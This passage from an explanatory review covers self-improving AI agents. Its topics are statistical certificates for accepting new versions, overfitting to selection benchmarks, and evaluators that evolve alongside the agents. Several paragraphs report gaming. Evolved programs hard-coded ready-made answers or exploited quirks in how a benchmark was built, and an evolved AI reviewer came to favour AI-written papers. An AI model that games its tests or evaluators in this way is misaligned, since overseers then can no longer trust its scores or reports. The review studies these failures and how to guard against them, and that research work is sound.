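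The guarantee holds only if the system settles on the new version before drawing the test data and failed attempts also use up their share of the budget. The program must also be unable to alter the tests or the record of the budget, whereas the Gödel machine could rewrite its own proof searcher.

One kind of certificate works like a series of bets. The tester starts with one dollar and bets a quarter of the current total on B in every paired test. The total grows by 25% when only B is right, shrinks by 25% when only A is right, and otherwise stays the same. If B is no better than A, the total does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α. The tester can therefore check the total after every bet and accept B as soon as it reaches 1/α dollars. With α at 5%, the target is $20, which takes 14 wins if there are no losses. With α at 0.005%, the target is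 $20,000, which takes 45.

In one experiment, Wu and colleagues let a program adjust its settings for a numerical calculation, for which they knew the true effect of every change. They ran it 2,000 times. When the program relied on a quick check with eight paired tests, in 76.5% of runs it accepted at least one change that wasn't an improvement. With certificates, this never happened, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the program needed about nine times as many tests. A simpler rule, which allowed each change a 5% chance of false acceptance without a shared budget, did just as well with slightly fewer tests.

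Simulations with artificial data also showed that a shared budget can lower the final scores, because it rejects more of the useful changes. It reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from between 3% and 4% to about 0.2%, but nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect. Dividing the budget therefore makes most sense when a false acceptance does real harm.

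Wu and colleagues also tried the method on a small image classifier. The first proposed version gained 11.7 points on the images used to choose it and 11.9 points in 25,000 fresh paired tests, so the system accepted it. The second gained 0.4 points on the images used to choose it but lost 0.02 in the fresh tests, so the system kept the old version. This shows that the procedure works in practice, but two decisions are too few to estimate how often it goes wrong.

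A looser rule would accept any change that isn't clearly worse. If the rule allows a loss of up to half a point each time, 20 changes can lower the score by ten points. Wu and colleagues cite a 2021 study of medical software by Feng and colleagues, who call this danger "bio-creep".

A strict budget has the opposite problem, because each new test is harder to pass. Wu and colleagues prove that if the evidence from each attempt can't exceed a fixed strength, the system will accept only finitely many changes. To keep improving, it has to collect stronger evidence over time.

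### Overfitting to the test

The certificates need fresh test data, but most self-improving systems reuse the same tasks. Suppose 80 agents are equally good and each solves 30% of tasks on average. If we test them all on 50 tasks and pick the best, its score will typically be about 46%, just by luck. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on Polyglot fit this pattern. Its best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. That was still a large improvement on the original agent's 14.2%.

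A system can also adapt to the particular tasks it sees. In *DarwinX* (2026), which evolves the software around a language model, the score used for selection rose from 50.5% to 100%, but the final system solved only 68.3% of new tasks. In *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026), a system that chose between versions using the tasks it learned from scored 100% on those tasks and 66.7% on the test. Choosing with separate tasks raised the test result only to 67.3%, so in this case separate tasks did more to make the score accurate than to improve the agent.

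More detailed feedback can make the problem worse. *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) studied systems that rewrite their own software for answering questions about videos. When these systems received little feedback beyond their scores, about 54% of a version's lead on the selection questions carried over to new ones. With the most detailed feedback, only 30% did, so a ten-point lead would shrink to about three points on new questions.

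Even separate test questions may not reveal overfitting if they come from the same benchmark. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) attributes an average of 89% of the gains from evolving such software to overfitting. Some of the evolved programs contained ready-made solutions or exploited patterns in how the benchmark's creators built the questions, and a few no longer used the language model. When the selection and test questions shared a pattern, a program that exploited it did well on both.

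*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports better results. It tested several versions of its system on four benchmarks that had not been used to select them, and the gains carried over. Some of the largest were in weather forecasting, which the selection tasks did not cover. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains also carried over to some extent. Its best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, and its best Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%.

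Self-improvement can produce general gains, but the score used to select new versions can't measure how general those gains are. To measure that, a system needs tasks from other sources, and it has to replace those tasks once they have influenced which versions it selects.

### When the test stops telling versions apart

A fixed test can also become too easy. In a July 2026 account of their work at Cambridge, Iacob and colleagues conclude that a self-improving agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it". They report that their systems improved for a while and then stalled. Once the agents were good enough, the evaluator gave them all about the same score, so the search could not identify which changes were improvements.

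Their Red Queen Gödel Machine improves some of its evaluators along with its agents. These evaluators are themselves AI agents, which judge work such as computer code, scientific papers or mathematical proofs. If evaluators could change freely, higher scores might just mean more lenient marking, so the system follows these rules:

- The evaluators stay fixed between checkpoints, so all agents face the same standard.
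- At a checkpoint, a new evaluator can replace the old one only if it does better on examples with known answers, such as proofs that people have already graded.
- After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator.

The system compares evaluators by a cautious estimate of their accuracy, so that a short lucky streak isn't enough to put one ahead. The estimate is the 5th percentile of the probability distribution for an evaluator's accuracy, given its results. It is about 55% for four right answers out of four, and about 80% for 45 out of 50.

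On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, the best agent from this system passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a system with a fixed evaluator. The system with the fixed evaluator found no better agent in the later part of its run. But the lead may be due to chance, because the published percentages all fit a total of 112 attempts, which would make the difference only eight attempts.

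*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that write mathematical proofs. With a fixed benchmark, the two highest-scoring agents solved 32.0% and 26.6% of the held-out problems. With a benchmark that became harder as the agents improved, the best agent solved 45.1%. This comparison somewhat favours the changing benchmark, because 45.1% was the best result among nine agents tested on those problems.

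The results are harder to interpret when no objective test exists. Iacob and colleagues measured the quality of AI-written papers by how often four AI reviewers accepted them. The acceptance rate rose from 21.8% to 40.5%, but human experts might not agree that the papers were better. One reviewer evolved under a fixed standard accepted AI-written papers up to 1.9 times as often as human ones. Iacob and colleagues reduced this bias by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted. This made the reviewers less accurate on papers with known decisions, though the final one was still right about 80% of the time.

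The examples with known answers keep the evaluators from drifting, but they also limit what the evaluators can learn to recognise. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge this and propose adding other goals while keeping the known answers as a safeguard. If the agents produce proofs or papers that no person can grade reliably, the system will get no new known answers and will have little basis for judging whether a new evaluator is better than the old one.
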